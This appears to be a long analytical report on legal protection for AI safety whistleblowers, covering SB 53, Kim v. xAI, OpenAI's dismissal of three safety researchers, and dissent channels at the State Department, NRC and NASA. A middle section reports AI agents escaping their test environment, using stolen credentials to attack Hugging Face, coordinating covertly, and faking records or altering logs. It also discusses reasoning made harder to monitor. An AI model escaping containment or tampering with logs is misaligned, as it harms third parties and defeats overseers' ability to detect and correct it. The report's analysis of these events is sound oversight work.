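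Timnit Gebru's and Margaret Mitchell's complaints about the treatment of women and Black employees are a different matter because employment discrimination is illegal, and Section 1102.5 was already in force. If either woman had made such a complaint to someone with authority to act on it, California's standard of proof would have helped her considerably. Google would have needed clear and convincing evidence for its best defence against Gebru, that she was going to leave anyway. But Gebru sent her last complaint to a mailing list of colleagues, and Google could have argued that they were the wrong recipients. Mitchell would still have faced Google's evidence that she had copied confidential documents.

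### *Kim v. xAI*

In his lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, Devin Kim says he gave warnings similar to both of the tester's. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint, Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that Kim repeatedly told xAI leaders in 2025 that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. It says he also studied Grok's biases with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and in August sent the legal department a report finding that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups.

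Kim gave Musk an update on the project on Friday 12 September. The following Monday Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor, dismissed him and said the project was "not working out". Kim had been due to present his work to the company's leaders that week. According to the complaint, Hendrycks objected during the meeting and later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason. The EEOC treats a changing explanation as a sign of pretext. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so only Kim's side of the story is public in any detail.

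xAI dismissed Kim two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so he is suing mainly under section 1102.5 and has to connect each warning to a breach of the law. For the weapons warnings, his lawyers cite a federal law against teaching people to make weapons. By their own description, this would involve users whom xAI knew, or had reason to know, intended violence. A chatbot company seldom knows that about a particular user. For the bias report they cite a California policy statement that AI should not discriminate, which reads more like a principle than a rule for companies. They also argue that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased.

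The consumer argument may be the most useful of these to other employees, because AI companies constantly advertise the safety of their products. An employee who can show that the advertising is false can report a breach of the law. Kim has to prove only that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI broke any of these laws, not that it did. He is also suing under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which since 2024 has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected complaint. xAI would then have to rebut that presumption.

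SB 53 would have simplified his case over the weapons warnings, but only for part of his time at xAI. He ran research tools until July 2025, when he moved full time to the safety team, so he probably would not have counted as a covered employee when he gave his earliest warnings. The law would not have covered the bias report.

No retaliation claim under SB 53 itself seems to have become public by early December 2026. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information every year about covered employees' reports. This should give the first indication of how many people use the law, but it will not show how many considered reporting and chose not to.

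### How often employees win

Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that a favourable standard of proof is not enough to protect whistleblowers. The act sets the same standard as section 1102.5, but employees rarely won in the first three years of decisions. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly found that they won 3.6% of cases at the initial investigation and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Many lost before anyone examined the employer's motive, because officials decided that the law did not cover them or their report.

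These figures are old, and a low success rate can mean that many claims were weak. They also don't show how many employers chose not to retaliate because of the law. But the reasons the claims failed are relevant to SB 53, because a company could try to get a claim thrown out early by arguing that it doesn't meet SB 53's definition of a covered employee or of a catastrophic risk.

Employees can also fail to connect their firing to their report. Meta asked a federal judge to permanently dismiss the fourth version of a complaint by a former head of cybersecurity at WhatsApp. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argued that he still had not shown that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports. An anonymous channel like the one in SB 53 protects employees by hiding their names, but it could make this knowledge harder to prove,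 because a manager who does not know who made a report can plausibly deny having punished them for it. A dated message to a named manager would be better evidence for an employee who later wants to sue.

### Trade secrets, opportunism and narrow coverage

Joshua Achiam objected to the "Right to Warn" letter, arguing that safety staff might publish dangerous secrets. This is a serious argument against protecting disclosures to newspapers, but a weak one against SB 53 or the federal bill, which do not protect them. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires state officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. Section 1102.5 is stricter and, according to Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*, does not cover revealing trade secrets at all. That exception could hurt AI employees, because a company might call almost any unpublished test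 result a trade secret.

An employee who expects to lose their job could also raise a safety concern first, to make dismissal look like retaliation. California's standard of proof makes this more tempting, since the company must then produce strong evidence of its real reason. SB 53 adds to the pressure by letting a judge issue a temporary order on "reasonable cause" to believe that the company retaliated. A company can protect itself by recording problems with someone's work when they occur, as the employer in the EEOC's safety rules example did. The employee also needs reasonable cause for the warning, and even a temporary order does not stop the company from disciplining them for unrelated conduct. Some opportunists will still extract a settlement. That seems acceptable if the law also protects a tester who has found a real danger, though nobody yet knows how common either case will be.

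SB 53's narrow coverage is harder to defend. Protecting only safety staff leaves out the engineer who discovers a catastrophic risk by accident and the contractor who tests models, though it keeps down the number of claims and concentrates protection on the people most likely to understand such a risk. To report a breach of SB 53's own rules, the engineer and the contractor must rely on some other protection, which for the engineer is section 1102.5. If the company has kept every promise in its framework and the model is still dangerous, the engineer's safest course is to persuade a covered colleague to report it.

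## Resignations and dismissals over AI safety, 2025–2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but several people who left AI companies around that time had raised objections that it does not cover. Others stayed and signed a public letter, apparently without punishment. OpenAI dismissed an executive and three safety researchers that year, and says it dismissed none of them for objecting.

### Economic research, erotic content and advertising at OpenAI

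Tom Cunningham, who studied AI's effects on the economy, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to *Wired*, he told colleagues in a parting message that his team was struggling to do rigorous research while also serving as an advocacy arm for the company. People familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. Miles Brundage, who had left a year earlier, also complained about limits on what he could publish.

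In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She had told colleagues that the company could not reliably keep teenagers away from it, and that its safeguards against child-exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false".

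Sex discrimination would be sufficient reason to dismiss an executive, and a company can seldom publish its evidence without exposing the colleague who complained. That secrecy would also hide a pretext, so outsiders cannot tell whether discrimination was the real reason for her dismissal. Her objection to lawful erotica had little legal protection, but section 1102.5 might cover her warning about child-exploitation material, which is illegal, if she gave it to someone with authority to act.

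Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in *The New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that a company paid by advertisers would be increasingly tempted to use this information, though she did not consider advertising wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Because Hitzig objected to a lawful business plan, she could do little except argue inside the company or leave.

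### The pacing letter and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories. Two years earlier, only four people then working at OpenAI had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, all anonymously.

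The pacing letter is good evidence that many AI employees can disagree with their company's direction and keep their jobs. Even the three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed wrote that, until then, they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". But signing the letter was a fairly safe way to object, because it disclosed no company secrets and no employer could easily dismiss hundreds of skilled researchers at once. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that some executives at the top AI companies also called for ways to avert disaster, such as slowing down. The signers therefore had far more allies than a tester who wants to delay one product a week before its launch.

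Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI systems could escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face contributed to the decision, although a rival company's agents carried it out. Coxon's warnings drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the industry. Nolan reported that Anthropic said that month it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also expand evaluators' access. NPR described Altman's promise as a response to that summer's safety concerns, so Coxon's influence is hard to separate from the attack's.

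### The attack on Hugging Face

After escaping from their test environment, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for information they needed for a task. In a letter to Altman summarising the later investigations, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, and that some 700 took part in the attack (Casar, 2026). Some faked records of their actions or tried to alter logs, and none alerted a human. Agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but OpenAI let the tests continue both times.

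Two employees had reportedly warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that they needed to test quickly to keep to the release schedule. *The New York Times* published this account, and House Democrats later cited the newspaper in a letter, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied to Casar's first questions in August.

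The executives did answer the objection, and a general warning about monitoring would not necessarily have told them that an attack was coming. But they gave a launch date as their reason for not fixing a safety problem, and ethics staff at other companies described the same obstacle to Ali and colleagues. On 29 October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the two employees had identified a fault the company could have fixed. It does not prove that better monitoring would have stopped the agents in July, because engineers who know how an attack unfolded can more easily design monitors to catch it.

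OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days of supervised access to internal records of the incident. They could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' first escape in May and a reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Casar complained that OpenAI had chosen the investigators itself and had not shown them everything its models had written. The investigators had used AI in their analysis and acknowledged that they could not rule out errors in it. METR called the investigation "brief" when it published the results on 26 August, and listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

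Despite these limits, much of what Casar knew about the scale of the attack came from outside reports like this one. METR needed someone inside OpenAI to explain the company's systems and records, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, filled that role.

### The search for a leak

On 1 September *The Information* reported that the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read these steps for signs of deception or forbidden plans. If a model does more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read, researchers lose one of their main ways to catch it misbehaving.

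OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began an investigation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in September the company's security team called in Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show it their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Some of the chats used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time.

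All three had worked on problems close to the subject of the article. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Before joining OpenAI, the three and researchers from across the industry had started a position paper that called readable chains of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. According to the *Journal*, they had also campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems open to outside scrutiny. Their work and opinions gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to question them about a leak on this subject, but also made them critics of the company.

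The company was also wary of spying. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. California generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' personal messages, except those reasonably believed to be relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI would probably rely on that exception.

The three researchers and Greenblatt deny that they exchanged confidential information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source for *The Information* and say they do not know who was. They argue that the article damaged their attempt to negotiate with other companies to limit unmonitorable designs. That makes them less likely sources, although someone alarmed by the design could have hoped that publicity would stop it.

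### What OpenAI told each researcher

OpenAI dismissed all three by 1 October. Each gives a different account of the reason.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says that nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, or when, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

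Balesni says OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers say in their joint letter that he discussed his work on industry commitments with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, and kept his managers informed. He also removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

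Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access to help with recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it. IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. She accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to end her access.

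The researchers published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. They also wanted written rules on working with outside organisations, so that employees would know what was allowed.

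The letter qualifies its denial on some points. According to the letter, Korbak "made every effort" to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni shared materials after removing what he considered sensitive. Given these descriptions, OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that they had shared something they should not have. It may also have applied a stricter standard afterwards than anyone had explained at the time. The letter does not mention the Signal chats, which the press reported later that month.

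### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's public explanation was consistent but vague. It first said that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

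OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also provided an internal memo that it said an unnamed research leader had shared with staff the day before the researchers went public. According to the memo, OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. OpenAI repeated publicly that it would still bring in outside evaluators.

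OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations was conciliatory, but it complicates the company's account. One recommendation was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. If OpenAI accepts that its rules on this needed to be clearer, it is harder to argue that Korbak and Balesni broke clear rules. The company has not said which policies it meant, and it may have had others in mind, such as those on sharing model designs or keeping records of business conversations.

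### Whether the law protected the researchers

A retaliation claim based on the researchers' contacts with METR and Greenblatt would almost certainly fail at the first step. Charlie Bullock of LawAI knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups. Bullock commented before the three researchers had told their side, and had no firm opinion on the dismissals because nobody yet knew what they had shared or with whom. Bullock added that the lack of legal protection did not make it right for OpenAI to dismiss them.

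Korbak's best answer to OpenAI, that talking to METR was his job, gives him little legal protection. An at-will employer can generally dismiss someone over how they did authorised work, even if its judgement is unfair. He would be better protected if he had reported OpenAI to the state attorney general.

The three would have a better claim based on what they said inside the company. At least Korbak and Balesni, who assessed dangerous behaviour in models, would probably be covered employees under SB 53. A general argument that the industry should keep its models' reasoning readable may be too broad to qualify as a report of a "specific and substantial danger". A written warning that a particular model was dangerous, or that OpenAI had skipped a safeguard promised in its Preparedness Framework, would be much stronger. None of the three has published such a warning. Casar had already asked the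 company how it classified the models in the Hugging Face incident and whether the required safeguards were in place before testing began. If the safeguards were not in place, any employee who said so internally may have reported a breach of the law.

The next step requires a punishment, and dismissal clearly counts as one. The researchers would then have to show that a protected report contributed to it. Their views were no secret, and by their account Balesni had discussed his work with top executives, so OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't know their views. The timing fits a leak investigation better than punishment for the pacing letter, because the letter appeared in July, while the phone searches and dismissals came within about a month of the article on Astra. But managers can also use a leak investigation to remove people they already found troublesome.

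If the researchers got that far, OpenAI would have to meet California's high standard of proof. Both sides may be unable to show whether the disappearing messages contained secrets. Many people use the feature for ordinary privacy, so turning it on proves little. But if OpenAI banned disappearing messages for company business and had enforced the ban against other employees too, it could rely on the breach of that rule alone.

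Some evidence of pretext already exists. Korbak says OpenAI mentioned only METR to him, while the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. But this apparent change of explanation rests on Korbak's memory of a conversation, because he says OpenAI gave him no written reason. A court could compel the company to produce its notes of the meeting and the findings of its investigation.

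Wang may have the best evidence of unfair treatment. By her account, her offence was an accident that an IT department mistake made possible, and she reported it immediately. OpenAI would have to show either that something more serious happened or that it dismisses other people for similar accidents. Even if her treatment was unfair, she would still need to connect her dismissal to a protected report, and coining the word "pacing" does not count as one.

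### What each account leaves unexplained

OpenAI's account explains why it dismissed these three but kept hundreds of other employees who had signed the pacing letter. The company was looking for a leak, suspected people who knew the subject, and found private conversations with an outsider. The account does not explain how an inquiry into model designs led to Wang's dismissal over an inbox. OpenAI also has not said what information the three mishandled. Nolan cites a *Bloomberg* report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may not be the same as model design.

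Balesni challenged OpenAI to write to the researchers with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not, because the dismissals were "pretextual". The company's silence only weakly supports that claim. Employers often avoid discussing dismissals when they might face a lawsuit, and a detailed explanation could reveal the information OpenAI wanted to protect. Those reasons justify withholding the details from the public, but are less convincing for withholding them from Korbak, who already knew what he had said to METR.

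The researchers' account explains why OpenAI objected to their outside contacts. Balesni also wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests". This is plausible because Korbak had helped outsiders investigate an embarrassing failure and Balesni wanted limits on a design that might give OpenAI an advantage. But the company's leaders had publicly taken a similar position on monitoring. The researchers' letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as wanting to "prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures". The researchers may therefore have been dismissed for acting on that opinion with outsiders, since holding it was not enough to get someone dismissed.

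Their account also fits poorly with what OpenAI did next. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of the four organisations in its programme of embedded assessors, though they had feared it would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. It may have included METR partly because the dismissals had attracted so much criticism.

Most plausibly, OpenAI was willing to admit outside evaluators on terms it controlled but wanted to stop its researchers from dealing with them informally. Nolan likewise saw the company as distinguishing between approved and unapproved sharing. This would explain OpenAI's continued work with METR, its anger about the Signal chats, and the researchers' belief that they had done nothing unusual. It would not excuse dismissing people for conduct the company had previously tolerated, if that is what happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in 2024.

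A company has good reasons to control such contact. OpenAI's rivals would benefit from knowing how Astra works, and a researcher who confides in a friend at a safety organisation cannot control who else hears it. But the investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on frank conversations between Korbak and people outside the company. If employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less to evaluators, even those OpenAI has invited in.

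That effect does not depend on OpenAI's real motive, because most employees cannot see the evidence. Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was that they "could be next, without being told why". The researchers reported in their letter that staff had already become afraid to speak. Nobody has measured how widespread this fear is, and the three had an obvious interest in describing their dismissals as a danger to the whole company. Even so, OpenAI could have reduced the uncertainty with little effort by giving each of them a written explanation and everyone else a clear rule.

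### The letter from House Democrats

After the first reports, Casar said publicly that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals, calling the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". The term is accurate in the everyday sense only if the researchers disclosed a danger, and it is probably wrong in the legal sense if they disclosed it to Greenblatt or METR. The researchers deny sharing anything confidential.

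The lawmakers asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. That question matters most for judging whether OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext. The lawmakers also wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, which would go well beyond current law.

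According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers asked the company to keep the pause until independent oversight existed. They listed 11 groups of questions and gave it until 13 November to answer.

No reply seems to have become public by early December. Casar had first written to OpenAI on 10 August. The company answered on 31 August, largely by pointing to its own publications and the outside investigations, but did not release the logs he had requested. He wrote again two days later, calling the response "insufficient" and repeating his questions about earlier escapes and about reports that OpenAI had disconnected monitoring systems during tests.

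Members of Congress who write a letter on their own cannot force a company to answer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can, and he issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena the same week it dismissed the researchers. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta's inquiry concerns cybersecurity incidents and risks from OpenAI's models, so it could establish whether the two employees who warned about monitoring were right without examining why Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs.

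## How governments, nuclear regulators and NASA protect internal dissent

The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had asked for written rules on working with outsiders. Some government bodies wrote rules for their internal critics decades ago, mostly after a disaster or an embarrassment. The US State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA let ordinary employees file a formal objection. Israeli military intelligence instead set up a unit whose job is to argue against its colleagues, which is closer to a contrarian role.

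These arrangements differ in what they require of leaders. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of six American agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), distinguishes between reporting a disagreement to leaders and resolving it. The State Department's channel only reports disagreements, whereas the NRC and NASA must decide them.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970 more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia. Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel* reports that after the letter leaked, President Nixon phoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire all the signers. The department did not fire them. Rogers had found that he was not getting accurate information about the war in Vietnam.

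In February 1971 the US State Department told its officers that they could submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty". The first detailed instructions did not oblige anyone to act on these statements. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected, and in April 1972 the department made the secretary's Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling and answering dissenting statements. Officials also hoped to stop leaks. William Macomber, who ran the department's reforms, said the right to dissent was very important but "we want to keep it in the house".

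The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its internal manual, lets employees who cannot get a view on foreign policy heard in the normal way send a telegram or memo marked "Dissent Channel". Nobody has to approve the message, and an ambassador who receives one must have it sent promptly, even if they disagree with it. The Policy Planning Staff immediately gives copies to the secretary of state and four other senior people. It must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The chair of the Open Forum checks each reply. Contractors and foreign employees cannot use the channel, and it does not cover complaints about management or fraud.

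The same chapter forbids any penalty for dissenting. Supervisors may not refer to a dissent unfavourably in a performance evaluation, or rate its author lower for the opinions in it. The inspector general investigates alleged reprisals. Anyone who punishes an author or reveals their name to unauthorised people faces discipline, up to dismissal.

Diplomats have used the channel sparingly. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. One former diplomat called it a "nuclear option", because it goes over a supervisor's head. But former senior officials told POGO that such channels may get little use because employees feel able to disagree informally.

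Dissent Channel messages have rarely led to visible policy changes. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) identified one apparent exception, a 1992 message on Bosnia that some people credit with helping to bring about the Dayton peace accords three years later. POGO cites another, a 2013 message in which the diplomat David Holmes argued that overlapping offices were hindering American policy in South Asia. According to the diplomats' union, it prompted the department's leaders to reassess the arrangement. Joseph Cassidy's experience seems more common. He challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, and does not recall getting a formal answer. Much later, he heard that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

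Berndt and Holzer say that dissents often feed into policy discussions and influence how leaders think about a problem years later. Berndt is a department historian and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they are well placed to know but not neutral. The department keeps nearly all the messages secret, so outsiders mostly learn about those that leaked. Some may have leaked because their writers had given up on persuading anyone inside.

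The ban on reprisals has not always worked. In April 1971, two months after the department announced the right to dissent, Archer Blood, the consul general in East Pakistan, and his staff protested that the United States was doing nothing about mass killings by the Pakistani army. Nixon's administration pressed Rogers to move Blood back to Washington. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia who had lost his career over his dissents. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but did not penalise the ambassador. In the 1990s the inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates who had opposed giving a visa to the president of Sinn Féin. Smith received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

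The inspector general did not substantiate the two most recent complaints it told POGO about, from 2014 and 2015. But retaliation of this kind is easy to hide, because the foreign service dismisses officers who are not promoted in time, and promotion depends on postings that colleagues assign on largely subjective grounds.

The department has also struggled to keep dissents confidential, especially when many people sign. A message about Syria signed by 51 diplomats leaked in 2016. John Kerry, then secretary of state, met several of them to discuss it. The next year, a message against President Trump's first travel ban, signed by about 1,000 employees, also leaked. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". Bethany Milton, the message's main author, told POGO that she never felt retaliated against but believed one colleague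 had suffered for it.

Congress may also demand these documents. In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the city might fall after American troops withdrew, and it fell the following month. Associated Press' *House GOP to subpoena Blinken over Afghanistan dissent cable* (2023) reports that the department refused to hand over the cable, arguing that it needed to protect the channel's integrity. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed it. According to Courthouse News' *Backing off contempt threat, McCaul agrees to view Afghanistan dissent channel*, he paused enforcement after the department offered to show him and the committee's senior Democrat a partly redacted copy, but he kept the subpoena in force and still wanted the full text. Employees write more frankly in confidence, but nobody can hold a leader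 responsible for ignoring a warning without knowing what it said.

More recently the department has given diplomats reasons to doubt that it wants dissent. Ten officers won an award from their union for a 2025 cable opposing the closure of the foreign aid agency USAID. One of them told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the secretary of state had publicly denied the cable existed. The department now considers "fidelity" in promotion decisions and tells officers to resolve uncertainty in favour of their chain of command. Writing as a vice president of the union, Rohit Nepal calls this an attempt to discourage views that differ from the administration's in *Fidelity, Dissent, and Hypocrisy*. The State Department manual still mentioned the channel in January 2026, but a cautious officer who read the promotion criteria would probably not use it.

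### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a year later the commission created its Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme. It added the Non-Concurrence Process in 2006 so that staff could object before a decision was final.

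The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects employees to discuss a disagreement with their supervisor before they file anything. If that fails and the disagreement is about a draft document, they can file a non-concurrence for management to consider. Once the agency has an established position, they have to file a differing professional opinion, which gets a much fuller review.

An employee or contractor starts a DPO by emailing the programme manager, and can stay anonymous by having a surrogate act for them. If the objection qualifies, the manager sets up a panel of at least three people. Where possible, the panel members know the subject and work outside the chains of command involved, and one should come from a list the objector supplies. Everyone agrees on a summary of the issues. The panel then reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report. An office director or regional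 administrator decides what to do, and an employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the executive director for operations. The objector can also ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their name.

The NRC aimed to finish within 120 days, but most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency revised both procedures in March 2026 to reduce the time each objection takes, in response to a law and an executive order intended to speed up licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also argued that dissent should not take up a disproportionate share of the agency's time. But faster reviews can be less independent. Under changes the NRC had already agreed to after a 2018 review, decision-makers can appoint a smaller panel,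 or none, if they think a fuller review is unnecessary, which gives managers more control over how closely an objection is examined.

From 2010 to 2018, staff filed an average of almost 15 non-concurrences and slightly more than three DPOs a year. According to POGO, it was not uncommon for the NRC to change or clarify a policy as a result. In 2019, for example, an employee objected to how the agency handled an issue with reactor fuel. The NRC first rejected the objection but clarified its policies after an appeal, and the executive director thanked the employee for "critical thinking, diverse perspectives, and honest feedback".

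Many employees nevertheless believe that using these procedures hurts their careers. The NRC (2014) reported that 18% worried that filing a DPO could affect their career development, and another 46% were unsure. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used the Non-Concurrence Process said it had lowered their performance rating. In 2016, every DPO user who answered a survey reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings.

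The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* points out that a single respondent could produce a figure of 100% like that last result, though its author had heard privately from more than one such person. A 2015 survey of the whole agency is better evidence, and only 68% of employees in it said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. These surveys record what people believe, not whether managers punished anyone. But the NRC acknowledged, in a report quoted in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), that believing retaliation happens can be enough to stop people from speaking up.

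Some of the stigma comes from senior staff. Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the NRC's four regions, filed a DPO and wrote in 2017 that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs". Raymond Gallucci, a scientist who had filed three, said managers then left him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's main expert. If that is true, the NRC lost his expertise in those groups and discouraged his colleagues.

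Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, believed the agency was ignoring the danger to a reactor downstream of a large dam. In 2012 he sent a report on this to several congressional offices. His superiors asked the inspector general to investigate. The inspector general, who is supposed to help protect whistleblowers, referred him to prosecutors for alleged computer fraud. Prosecutors declined to bring a case, and Criscione was still working at the NRC in 2020.

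### NASA after *Columbia*

When the space shuttle *Columbia* launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off and hit its left wing. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to judge the damage, but managers refused to get them. *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. *Technical Authority Process*, a NASA staff presentation, gives this refusal as an example of production pressure leading the agency to pay too little attention to safety. Its other example is the 1986 launch of *Challenger*, which went ahead despite concerns about seals in cold weather.

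NASA (2013) traces the creation of its technical authorities to the findings of the board that investigated the *Columbia* accident. Technical authorities are specialists in engineering, safety and health who can challenge the managers running a programme. They have independent funding and their own chain of command, which leads up to the head of NASA. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, if they disagree with programme managers, the dispute goes to the next level of both chains of command.

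The board's findings also led NASA to create a procedure now called formal dissent. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the objector must have a sound rationale rather than just a preference for another option, must consider the matter important enough for senior managers, and must specifically ask for the procedure. The two sides then write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The relevant manager decides, and the objector can appeal level by level to the head of the agency. The technical authorities see the case through the process, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

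NASA sets no deadline for a decision. Nigel Packham, a safety manager who helped with two cases, said they took four to seven months. *Columbia* was in orbit for 16 days, so a dispute over images would have needed a much faster decision. In urgent cases, managers can hear both sides in person without the written document, which would have suited the engineers in 2003.

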